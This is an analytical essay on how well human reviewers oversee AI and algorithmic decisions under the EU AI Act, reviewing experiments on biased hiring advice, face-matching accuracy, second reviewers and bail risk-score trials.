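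The task also made little use of recruiters' expertise, because people do not learn in recruitment how to guess from someone's age and income how fast they add numbers. A recruiter who knows the job being filled might spot a bad recommendation more easily, or might only be more confident in a prejudice.

A larger problem is that the three groups show how advice changes people's decisions, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether people reduce the harm a system would otherwise do. Testing this requires comparing the generic AI alone with the same AI plus a person. Participants very likely discriminated less than the AI would have alone, because it strongly favoured men and they followed it so loosely. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination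 and may even perpetuate it. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but insufficient review can still be better than none. However, tossing a coin for each pair would also have diluted the bias, so a reduction in discrimination doesn't by itself show that people exercised oversight.

### The Washington résumé experiment

An experiment at the University of Washington allows the more direct comparison. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 US adults to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants saw five male candidates. Two were white and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations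 indicated each candidate's race.

Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five candidates. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

Participants first completed a round without AI, then rounds with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, but they based its moderate bias on three real language models that they had used to rank the résumés. For some participants, they reversed the direction of the bias. In the severely biased rounds, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates.

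| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
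| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's. Under severe bias, they corrected it slightly. In high-status jobs, a system that always favoured white candidates was 50 points away from even treatment, and participants ended up about 40 points away, so review removed roughly a fifth of the bias. In low-status jobs, it removed roughly 30%. Without AI, the same people had treated the groups about equally, so most of the discrimination in the final choices came from the system.

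In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." This is worrying because the moderate-bias condition was the one based on real models.

The participants' choices are partly defensible because the four serious candidates were equally good, so using the AI to break a tie did not mean passing over a better person. Participants also saw only one round at each level of bias, and they could not tell from a single round that a system favoured white candidates three times out of four. They received a flat payment, and many had little or no experience of hiring. The researchers excluded the 15% of all rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate.

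These differences probably explain why people followed the AI more closely in Washington than in the JRC experiment. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income and education, and they had opinions about which of these mattered. The Americans had little besides the recommendation on which to base a decision. A caseworker handling a borderline claim, where human judgement is supposed to matter most, is in a similar position to the Americans.

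### Trials of possible remedies

Wilson and colleagues also tested a remedy that many employers already use in training, the implicit association test. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here racial groups and social status. Faster sorting suggests a stronger mental link between the paired categories. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and the others took it afterwards.

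Taking the test first seemed to make people's choices less stereotyped. In high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13% and the preference for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The effect was also on which candidates people preferred for which jobs, regardless of what the AI recommended. The test may therefore have weakened participants' own stereotypes without making them more resistant to stereotypes in the AI's recommendations.

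Scepticism about the AI protected against some biases more than others. Some participants said that its recommendations had not been important to them. When severe bias matched the familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, these participants' choices shifted by only 4% on average compared with the round without AI. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49.3%. They seem to have recognised only the kind of discrimination they expected.

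General warnings have shown little effect so far. The JRC researchers warned one group about its system and reassured the other, and both groups followed the advice equally. No group received the generic AI without a warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without one. People may do better when they notice the bias themselves. In an experiment with German and Turkish candidates, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) found that people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias, as Wilson and colleagues report. An agency could help caseworkers notice bias by showing them several of the system's past refusals side by side, though that remedy still needs to be tested.

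Explanations often help less than hoped, too. The JRC participants could see the minus signs next to "Female", a clear sign of discrimination, but the AI's bias still affected their choices. The format also misled some participants, who criticised the AI in interviews for judging each characteristic in isolation, although the models could combine them and only the display kept them separate. Older experiments on accuracy had similar results. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate.

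*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In the experiment, 48 non-experts in the US granted or denied parole to fictional candidates, whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the model was between ethnic groups and which features contributed to the bias. On most measures, the gaps between groups were significantly smaller when participants had the recommendations and chart than when they decided alone.

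A simpler explanation is the number of decisions. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the gap between each person's accuracy for the two ethnic groups, ignoring which group it favoured. With only four decisions per group, even a perfectly fair person will often show a large gap by luck. The last column below gives the average gap for someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups, close to the participants' actual accuracy.

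| Condition | Decisions per ethnic group | Average accuracy gap in the trial | Average gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 26.7 points |
| With recommendations | 8 | 16.7 points | 19.2 points |
| With recommendations and chart | 16 | 11.1 points | 13.7 points |

The gaps in the trial are no bigger than chance would produce, and they shrink as the number of decisions grows, much as chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but these figures suggest that they did. The chart also contained no real information about the advice. Its bias levels came from a random number generator, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the chart made anyone fairer. A repeat with equal numbers of decisions and a model that is actually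 biased could settle whether it does.

Neither the JRC nor the Washington experiment compared people who were reminded of their responsibility with people who were not. The JRC interviews suggest that the wording of a reminder would matter. A banker who hears "you are responsible for this decision" may think first of the bank's losses, so a useful reminder would have to mention the applicant's right to equal treatment.

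The most promising change may be to withhold the AI's recommendation. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, tools that withheld it left people's threshold roughly unchanged. But that experiment did not involve discrimination, and an agency that buys an AI to save time may not want one that leaves the whole decision to its staff.

### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The most obvious omission from these experiments is workload. A caseworker on the fortieth file of the day has more reason to accept whatever the system recommends. The Washington session lasted only about 25 minutes, and the JRC participants made only 12 choices. The four-minute limit in Washington imitated time pressure, but only for four rounds.

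Participants in these experiments did not risk their careers by disagreeing with the AI. At work, an override may require a written justification or annoy a manager who wants the queue cleared. The JRC interviewees' loyalty to their employers suggests that such pressure would strongly influence reviewers' decisions. Pressure can also help the applicant, since a recruiter who fears a discrimination claim may check more carefully than someone earning a few euros in an online study.

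The biases were also far more frequent than many real faults. The generic AI graded women lower in every mixed pair, and the severe Washington system favoured one group every time. If people miss a bias that affects every case, they are unlikely to catch a faulty refusal that occurs once in a hundred files.

Participants did not meet any applicants either. The JRC professionals thought their strength was judging individual situations and "soft" qualities, which six lines of data cannot convey. A caseworker can phone a claimant and learn why a payslip is missing. The experiments may therefore underestimate reviewers who use such opportunities well. They may also underestimate prejudice, because hearing an applicant's accent can trigger it.

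The advice in these experiments was simpler than what many professionals now get. Participants saw grades, labels or charts, and none could question a language model and get a fluent written defense of its recommendation. Benk and Miller note this limitation in their own experiment and call for research on people who have extended exchanges with an AI. A written argument might help reviewers notice a bad reason for a recommendation, or it might make that reason more persuasive.

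Outside the laboratory, people may also decide when to look at the advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender bias among recruiters at the company Jobindex, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a system has offered them a list of recommended candidates before they start searching. They choose whether to consult it for each job, often based on the industry and how hard the job seems to fill. This is closer to real oversight than any of the experiments, but the jobs with and without AI advice differ from the start. If the shortlists for jobs with AI advice include fewer women, the recommendations may be the cause, or the recruiters may have consulted them more often for jobs in male-dominated industries.

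## Tests of what reviewers know and can do

Neither of the two large experiments chose people for their skill at checking an AI system, so better-qualified reviewers might catch more errors. The AI Act is based on this expectation, since Article 26(2) requires deployers to pick competent and trained people, but it doesn't specify what they should be competent in.

### Four kinds of competence

A caseworker who checks benefit refusals could need to know about:

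- the field, such as which documents prove a claimant's income
- the system's failures, such as a tendency to misread scanned payslips
- rights law, such as when a rule about address history amounts to indirect discrimination
- group statistics, such as whether a ten-point gap in approval rates is more than chance.

Reviewers can know a subject well without fully understanding the AI system or their own role in checking it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They knew the subject, but they wanted a clearer idea of their role and of how the system reached its grades.

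Knowledge isn't enough to make a reviewer effective either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions:

- **Understanding:** the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it.
- **Power to intervene:** the reviewer can really change the system or its effects, unlike someone with a broken stop button.
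- **Self-control:** the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, and is not too exhausted or bored to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to do the job properly.

All four kinds of competence in the earlier list help with understanding, so an exam in them does not test most of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person could pass any exam on how the system works.

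On this account, someone who has understanding, power and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. So a caseworker who can't understand a case in the 15 seconds allowed per file is not an effective reviewer, and it would be unfair to blame them for the outcome.

The conditions describe what an evaluator should look for but don't set a threshold for passing. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much understanding is sufficient, because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. They also find little in Article 14 that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law mostly concerns what people do. This gap matters because an employer's instructions can undermine the intentions of even a well-meaning reviewer. In another of their examples, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. The manager can't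 do both if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

### Dividing the work in a hiring office

Gaube and colleagues propose splitting oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. An organisation that does this doesn't need any one person to have every competence. In their example, job applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate. The errors are worse for people whose first language isn't English, so their scores can fall for reasons unrelated to the job.

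| | Hiring manager (real-time) | Technician (systemic) | Compliance officer (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Assessing applicants and using the system | Technical benchmarks | Fairness problems |
| What they check | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Benchmarks, fairness measures and shifts in scores between groups | Whether problems that the others report are fairness issues |
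| What they can do | Ignore the score and assess the applicant themselves | Warn the others or stop the scoring | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a remedy |

Suppose an applicant with a strong accent scores 35%. The manager sees a warning about the transcript, watches the video and sets the score aside. That helps one applicant, but the manager can't tell whether others are affected. The technician can see that scores have dropped for non-native speakers but may not know whether the law allows it. The compliance officer should know whether it does, but hears of the problem only if the manager or the technician reports it.

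The example also shows how such a division can go wrong. The manager is responsible for making sure that hiring follows anti-discrimination law, but the training in the example covers only applicants and the system. The manager also answers to a group leader for finishing the task quickly, the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template, they noticed that two designated overseers may each leave the problem to the other. They tested whether people could use the template but did not test whether the arrangement catches more faults.

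### Face matching as a test of skill

To measure any of these skills, a tester needs cases with known answers. Face matching provides them, because a tester who took two photographs knows whether they show the same person.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at their desks in the Sydney Passport Office on normal working days. Students came up to them as applicants, and a laptop showed the officer a photo for ten seconds, either of the applicant or of another student who looked similar. The officers accepted 14% of the false photos and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. If rejecting a false photo counts as a hit, their d′ was about 2.6, far above the 1.1 that experts reached when they checked AI ratings in *EduPanel*.

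Even so, impostors are rare at a real counter. If one applicant in 1,000 were an impostor, officers with these error rates would turn away about 70 honest people for each impostor they caught. The test was also easier than the job in some ways. The photos were only days old, and the researchers chose each lookalike from a small and varied group of students, while a real fraudster can look for a closer resemblance.

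The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but years of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. On a standard face-matching test, they scored 79.2%, compared with a norm of 81.3%. On photos taken years apart, they took much longer than a group of students and were no more accurate overall. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether they decided correctly, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Caseworkers who never hear what happened to a claimant also lack this feedback.

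Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would score about 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend selecting staff by testing them.

Some specialists do much better as a group. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on the same difficult pairs of photos. Forensic examiners compare faces slowly and in detail, sometimes for use in court. Facial reviewers compare them faster and less rigorously. Super-recognisers have no such training but are naturally good at recognising faces. People rated each pair from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person). Accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair,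 with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | Number tested | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

The professionals had three months to complete the test and the students had one session, so the students may have scored low partly because they had less time. But time alone doesn't explain the face examiners' lead, because the fingerprint examiners also had three months and did much worse.

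Job titles are still a poor guide to individual ability. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student. David White, who worked on both studies, said in a statement from his university, UNSW (2018), that this variation is a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner.

### What training and selection can do

Employers usually respond to such errors by sending people on a course. Many organisations treat attending a face-matching course as proof of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 courses that police, passport and border agencies use. Only two mentioned research on how often people make mistakes.

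The researchers then tested four of the courses by comparing trainees' accuracy before and after with that of a control group:

- Two one-hour online courses did not improve accuracy among 60 students.
- A half-day course did not improve accuracy among 204 staff of an Australian government agency, who had done such work for seven years on average.
- A three-day course for UK police staff brought some improvement, but it was small and varied from test to test.

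After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had become more accurate, so an agency that judged the course by its feedback forms would have kept it.

A training certificate therefore shouldn't count as proof of competence under the AI Act. Some kinds of training may still work. Towler and colleagues did not test the long mentoring and practice that forensic examiners get, and they call for research on it. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs. It links the forensic examiners' skill to mentorship and exhaustive deliberation, and recommends practice with feedback on both fake documents and false identities.

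Selecting reviewers for ability looks more promising than training them in short courses. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 76% on a difficult task modelled on passport checks, against 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant, though with only seven super-recognisers the test could easily have missed a real one. The result suggests that an agency could gain more from briefly testing applicants than from giving unselected staff years of experience.

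### Checking an algorithm's match

Those tests mostly asked people to compare two faces unaided, whereas a reviewer usually sees faces that software has already picked out. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) copied the procedure that the Australian passport service uses to detect fraud. Software searched a database of more than a million passport photos and returned the eight that most resembled the applicant. Participants had to say which of the eight, if any, showed the applicant.

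Students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants and 39% of children. Half the lists contained no matching person, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher, which again suggests that some people have the skill but that doing the job doesn't teach it.

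The task is hard because the software searches a huge database for the faces most like the applicant's, so even the wrong candidates look similar. A better algorithm may leave the reviewer with fewer wrong matches, but those that remain could be more convincing.

Reviewers can also make an accurate system worse. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with answers from a simulated system. Participants knew the system was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with its help. But the system alone would have made two mistakes in 40 pairs, while participants using it averaged about three and a half, because they overturned some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

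Participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more than those who didn't. But a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 95%, which was above the average, while missing both of the system's errors. An employer who hires reviewers for overall accuracy may therefore end up with people who just agree with the system. Measuring the share of the system's errors that each reviewer catches would identify them. A few participants reached 100% with help, so they must have corrected both errors without overturning any correct answers.

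Participants' confidence in their own ability was unrelated to their accuracy, so it did not help identify these people. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), face masks made reviewers less accurate and more easily swayed by the algorithm, but no less confident. Experts may be better at judging their own accuracy. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (2022), Hahn, Tang and colleagues found that the more confident people in both groups tended to be more accurate.

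Laboratory systems like Carragher's make more mistakes than the best real ones, many of which exceed 99.9% accuracy on high-quality images. Real mistakes can also be easier to spot. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) notes that even good algorithms sometimes match people of different sexes, which most reviewers would notice. The paper suggests sending people only the cases in which the system is uncertain. This would save reviewers from overturning many correct answers, but nobody would see the errors the system was confident about.

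### When a second reviewer helps

Because of the risk of false matches, Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires at least two reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

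Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to them. This large exception covers the settings in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each accepts a false match with probability *m*, the chance that both accept it is

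*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The table borrows the Sydney officers' error rates (14% of false photos accepted, 6% of genuine ones rejected) and assumes that both reviewers must agree before a match counts.

| Correlation between errors | Both confirm a false match | At least one rejects a true match |
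|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 6.0% |

If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the second reviewer prevents six out of seven of the false matches that would have got past one person, but if both always make the same errors, the second prevents none. A pair with unrelated errors will also reject more true matches, which seems acceptable when the alternative is acting against the wrong person.

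Two reviewers' decisions are unlikely to be completely independent, even if the reviewers never speak. Some pairs of faces are hard for everyone to judge, and searches of large databases tend to produce such pairs. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision has another reason to agree. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests that countersigning isn't enough, but the provision doesn't expressly forbid showing the second reviewer what the first decided.

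Both reviewers also know that the system has found a match. Research summarised in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that people are more accurate when the algorithm is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Two reviewers influenced in the same way will tend to repeat the algorithm's error. An agency could reduce this influence by adding pairs of faces that the system has rejected to the reviewers' queue without labelling them. Reviewers could then infer much less about the right answer from a pair being in the queue.

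Combining independent judgements can greatly improve accuracy. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four examiners who had worked alone, the median accuracy was perfect. One examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners, probably because a person and a machine are misled by different things. But the researchers did the averaging, and no examiner saw the algorithm's score. As Carragher and colleagues note, experiments in which people see the algorithm's answer before they decide have not produced such gains. Reviewers under Article 14(5) are closer to the people in those experiments, because they start from the system's match. Sterz and colleagues mention a remedy that would also suit a benefits office, which is to show reviewers the output only after they have reached their own view of the case.

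### From scans to rights

In face matching, the tester knows the right answer from the start, whereas in radiology it may come later, for example from another scan or an operation. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior colleague audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The hospital could test the radiologist with old scans whose outcomes it already knows.

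Reviewers would have to take the test repeatedly, because skill can fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, since they get less practice and less feedback. They cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as a sign that this can happen in medicine. A radiologist who did well before using an AI tool may do worse after five years with it, so the test should include some scans that the radiologist reads without the AI's help.

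Some questions of rights law also have known answers, because courts have settled them. An agency could ask reviewers whether refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct or indirect discrimination, or whether a person's country of birth establishes their ethnic origin, and mark their answers against the judgments. It could test statistical competence in the same way, by asking whether a ten-point gap between two groups of 20 claimants proves anything.

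Exam candidates know there is a legal problem to find, but a reviewer reading a file has to notice it unprompted. Someone who can define indirect discrimination may still approve a refusal based on gaps in address history without questioning it. The face-matching courses give employers reason to be wary of relying on exams, since they taught facial anatomy and people who took the half-day course still got no better at recognising faces.

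A more realistic test would hide rights problems in ordinary files, but someone would have to decide which files contain one. Without an agreed standard of fairness, the closest substitute for an answer key is a panel of experts who judge the same files separately. The agency would have to check how far the experts agree before relying on their verdicts.

Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two equality lawyers each read 100 refusals and each flag 20 as possible indirect discrimination. They agree on 80 of the 100 files, which sounds good. But they both flagged only 10 files, so each lawyer rejected half of the other's concerns. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

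κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each flag 20% of files at random would agree on 68% of them (0.2² + 0.8²). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An agency that graded caseworkers against one of these lawyers' answers would fail many who agreed with the other lawyer.

Even strong agreement wouldn't prove the experts right, because they may all make the same mistake. Face matching shows that agreement differs from accuracy. Hahn and colleagues found that forensic examiners agreed with each other more than super-recognisers did, although both groups were highly accurate. Researchers can check answers in face matching by looking up who is in the photograph, but they can't check a panel of lawyers this way on questions that no court has decided.

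The agency could still use the panel to score caseworkers on the files where nearly all the experts agreed. On the disputed files, it could score them only on whether they noticed a question that someone else should decide.

### Legal training or a specialist layer

This bears on who should handle rights questions. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who oversee hiring and credit systems may need training in ethical and moral reasoning. Sterz and colleagues likewise say that a reviewer sometimes can't assess a risk without knowledge of norms or culture. The caseworker may be the only person who reads the file, so a problem they don't recognise may never reach anyone else.

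The case for specialists is that the test for indirect discrimination is too complicated to teach in a short course, and that caseworkers lack the group data it often requires. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues leave the final judgement on fairness to the compliance officer.

But specialists can judge only the files they receive. Suppose 100 files out of 10,000 contain a rights problem, caseworkers refer 40 of the 100, and specialists judge 90% of those correctly. The office then catches 36. Perfect specialists would raise that to 40, while caseworkers who referred 60 would raise it to 54 with specialists still at 90%. Referrals also add to the specialists' work. If caseworkers also referred a tenth of the 9,900 files without a rights problem, specialists would have to read another 990 files.

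It therefore makes sense to train caseworkers mainly in what to refer, and to leave legal judgements to people who make them regularly. Technicians would still have to look for patterns that no single file shows. The agency can test caseworkers with planted files, counting both the problems they refer and the sound cases they refer by mistake. The specialists need to be tested too, because a law degree doesn't guarantee skill any more than a passport officer's years of service do, and even judges seem to differ in skill.

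## Trials and outcome data from courts and child protection agencies

If experts can't agree on which decisions were right, an agency can look at what happened afterwards. Courts record who misses a hearing, and hospitals record which children arrive with injuries. Most studies of this kind come from the United States, where bail judges and child protection workers have long used risk scores. Because these scores come from simple statistical tools that are far less capable than current AI, the studies are better evidence of how officials respond to a score than of how well a modern system would predict outcomes.

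Real outcomes are also harder to interpret than laboratory results. A court's decision changes the outcome, since a person in jail can't miss a hearing. Arrest records depend on where the police look, just as the benefits agency's records of irregularities depend on whom it investigates.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Selective labels are the biggest obstacle. This means that the data show an outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Suppose a judge decides whether to release 100 arrested people before trial, with a recommendation based on a risk score for each.

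| | People | Failed to return to court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released them, score recommended release | 50 | 7 |
| Judge released them, score recommended detention | 10 | 5 |
| Judge detained them, score recommended release | 20 | unknown |
| Judge detained them, score recommended detention | 20 | unknown |

The judge released 12 people who didn't return to court. Nobody learns how many of the 40 detained people would have returned, so the judge could have made anywhere from 12 to 52 mistakes.

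The judge and the score disagreed about 30 people. The judge released 10 of them against the score's recommendation. Five returned and five did not, so the judge and the score were each wrong about five. Whether the court would have done better by following the score therefore depends on the other 20, whom the judge detained against the recommendation. If 15 of them would have failed to return, the judge made 10 fewer mistakes than the score. If only five would have, the judge made 10 more.

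A judge may have detained people because of something the data leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. An analyst who assumes they would have behaved like released people with the same score could therefore be wrong.

### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, got around part of this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risk that the person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can grant a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash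 bail, which the person must pay to get out. (Some people do pay, so cash bail does not always mean jail.)

Random assignment helps because the two groups should contain about the same number of people, *R*, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 600 of these people and judges with it give them to 620, then *R* − 600 people in the first group and *R* − 620 in the second get cash bail needlessly. Nobody knows *R*, but it cancels out when the two numbers are subtracted, so the score has prevented 20 needless cash bail decisions.

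The table gives the judge's actual decisions, with figures from the 2024 preprint of the same paper.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both for signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge for signature bond, score for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge for cash bail, score for signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and score both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

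Seeing the score made the judge agree with it more often, in about 75% of cases instead of 70%. It did not make the decisions significantly more accurate overall, or for white or non-white people separately.

As in the European hiring experiment, that comparison shows only how advice changes people's decisions. To test oversight, we have to compare the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations. No court let the score decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the difference. The range was still informative because in most disagreements the judge granted a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, and the outcome can be observed in those cases.

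Following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge had the score. Among non-white people, the score's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's without the score. The results for white people were ambiguous, so the contrast doesn't prove that the score treated the two groups differently. The score was not clearly better than the judge at identifying people who would be arrested again.

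Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For rearrest, the judge alone was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. For violent rearrest, the threshold in the preprint is only 0.35. The score alone was never clearly better.

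This is some of the best evidence that a person can reduce the harm an algorithm would do. But the judge did about as well without seeing the score, so the county could have protected people about as well by not using it. The score may also have done worse partly because its threshold for recommending cash bail was low. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, so the county might have avoided some needless bail by changing the formula. Grimon and Mills (2026) also point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection, that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge.

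The same method can test a system that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the information behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 also would have imposed much more needless cash bail than the judge. Current models might do better, and a court could test them on old cases before using one in a new case.

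### What the full trial and its sister trial add

The final results cover hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the score changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with the second-highest rating for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the group with the score were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

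One likely reason is that the score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well. Another is that cash bail made little difference to how people behaved. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If a quarter of people get cash bail, as in the interim data, at least four in five of them would have behaved the same without it.

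This weakens the interim study's definition of a correct decision, which counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore propose judging decisions by what would happen under each option. They distinguish people who would not offend under either option, people whom cash bail would stop from offending, people whom it would cause to offend, and people who would offend regardless. This is closer to what a court needs to know, but estimating it requires stronger assumptions.

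They apply the idea to a sister trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 cases, where the judges were harsher than the score. When the score recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the score and about 72% of the time after seeing it. The outcome that matters can't be observed in these disagreements, as in the invented example, so the researchers have to assume that they can account for everything that influenced the judge. This is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere, because judges decided from an electronic file without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

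*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the Dane County court would receive the PSA score in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020. The trial's final report came four years later.

### Kentucky and the judges who override

From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment, as part of a reform meant to reduce imprisonment and its costs. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Judges' overrides therefore prevented most of the expected increase.

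The recommendations still had an effect in borderline cases. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in these borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even though the underlying predictions had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, who can point to the official advice if a defendant they release commits a crime.

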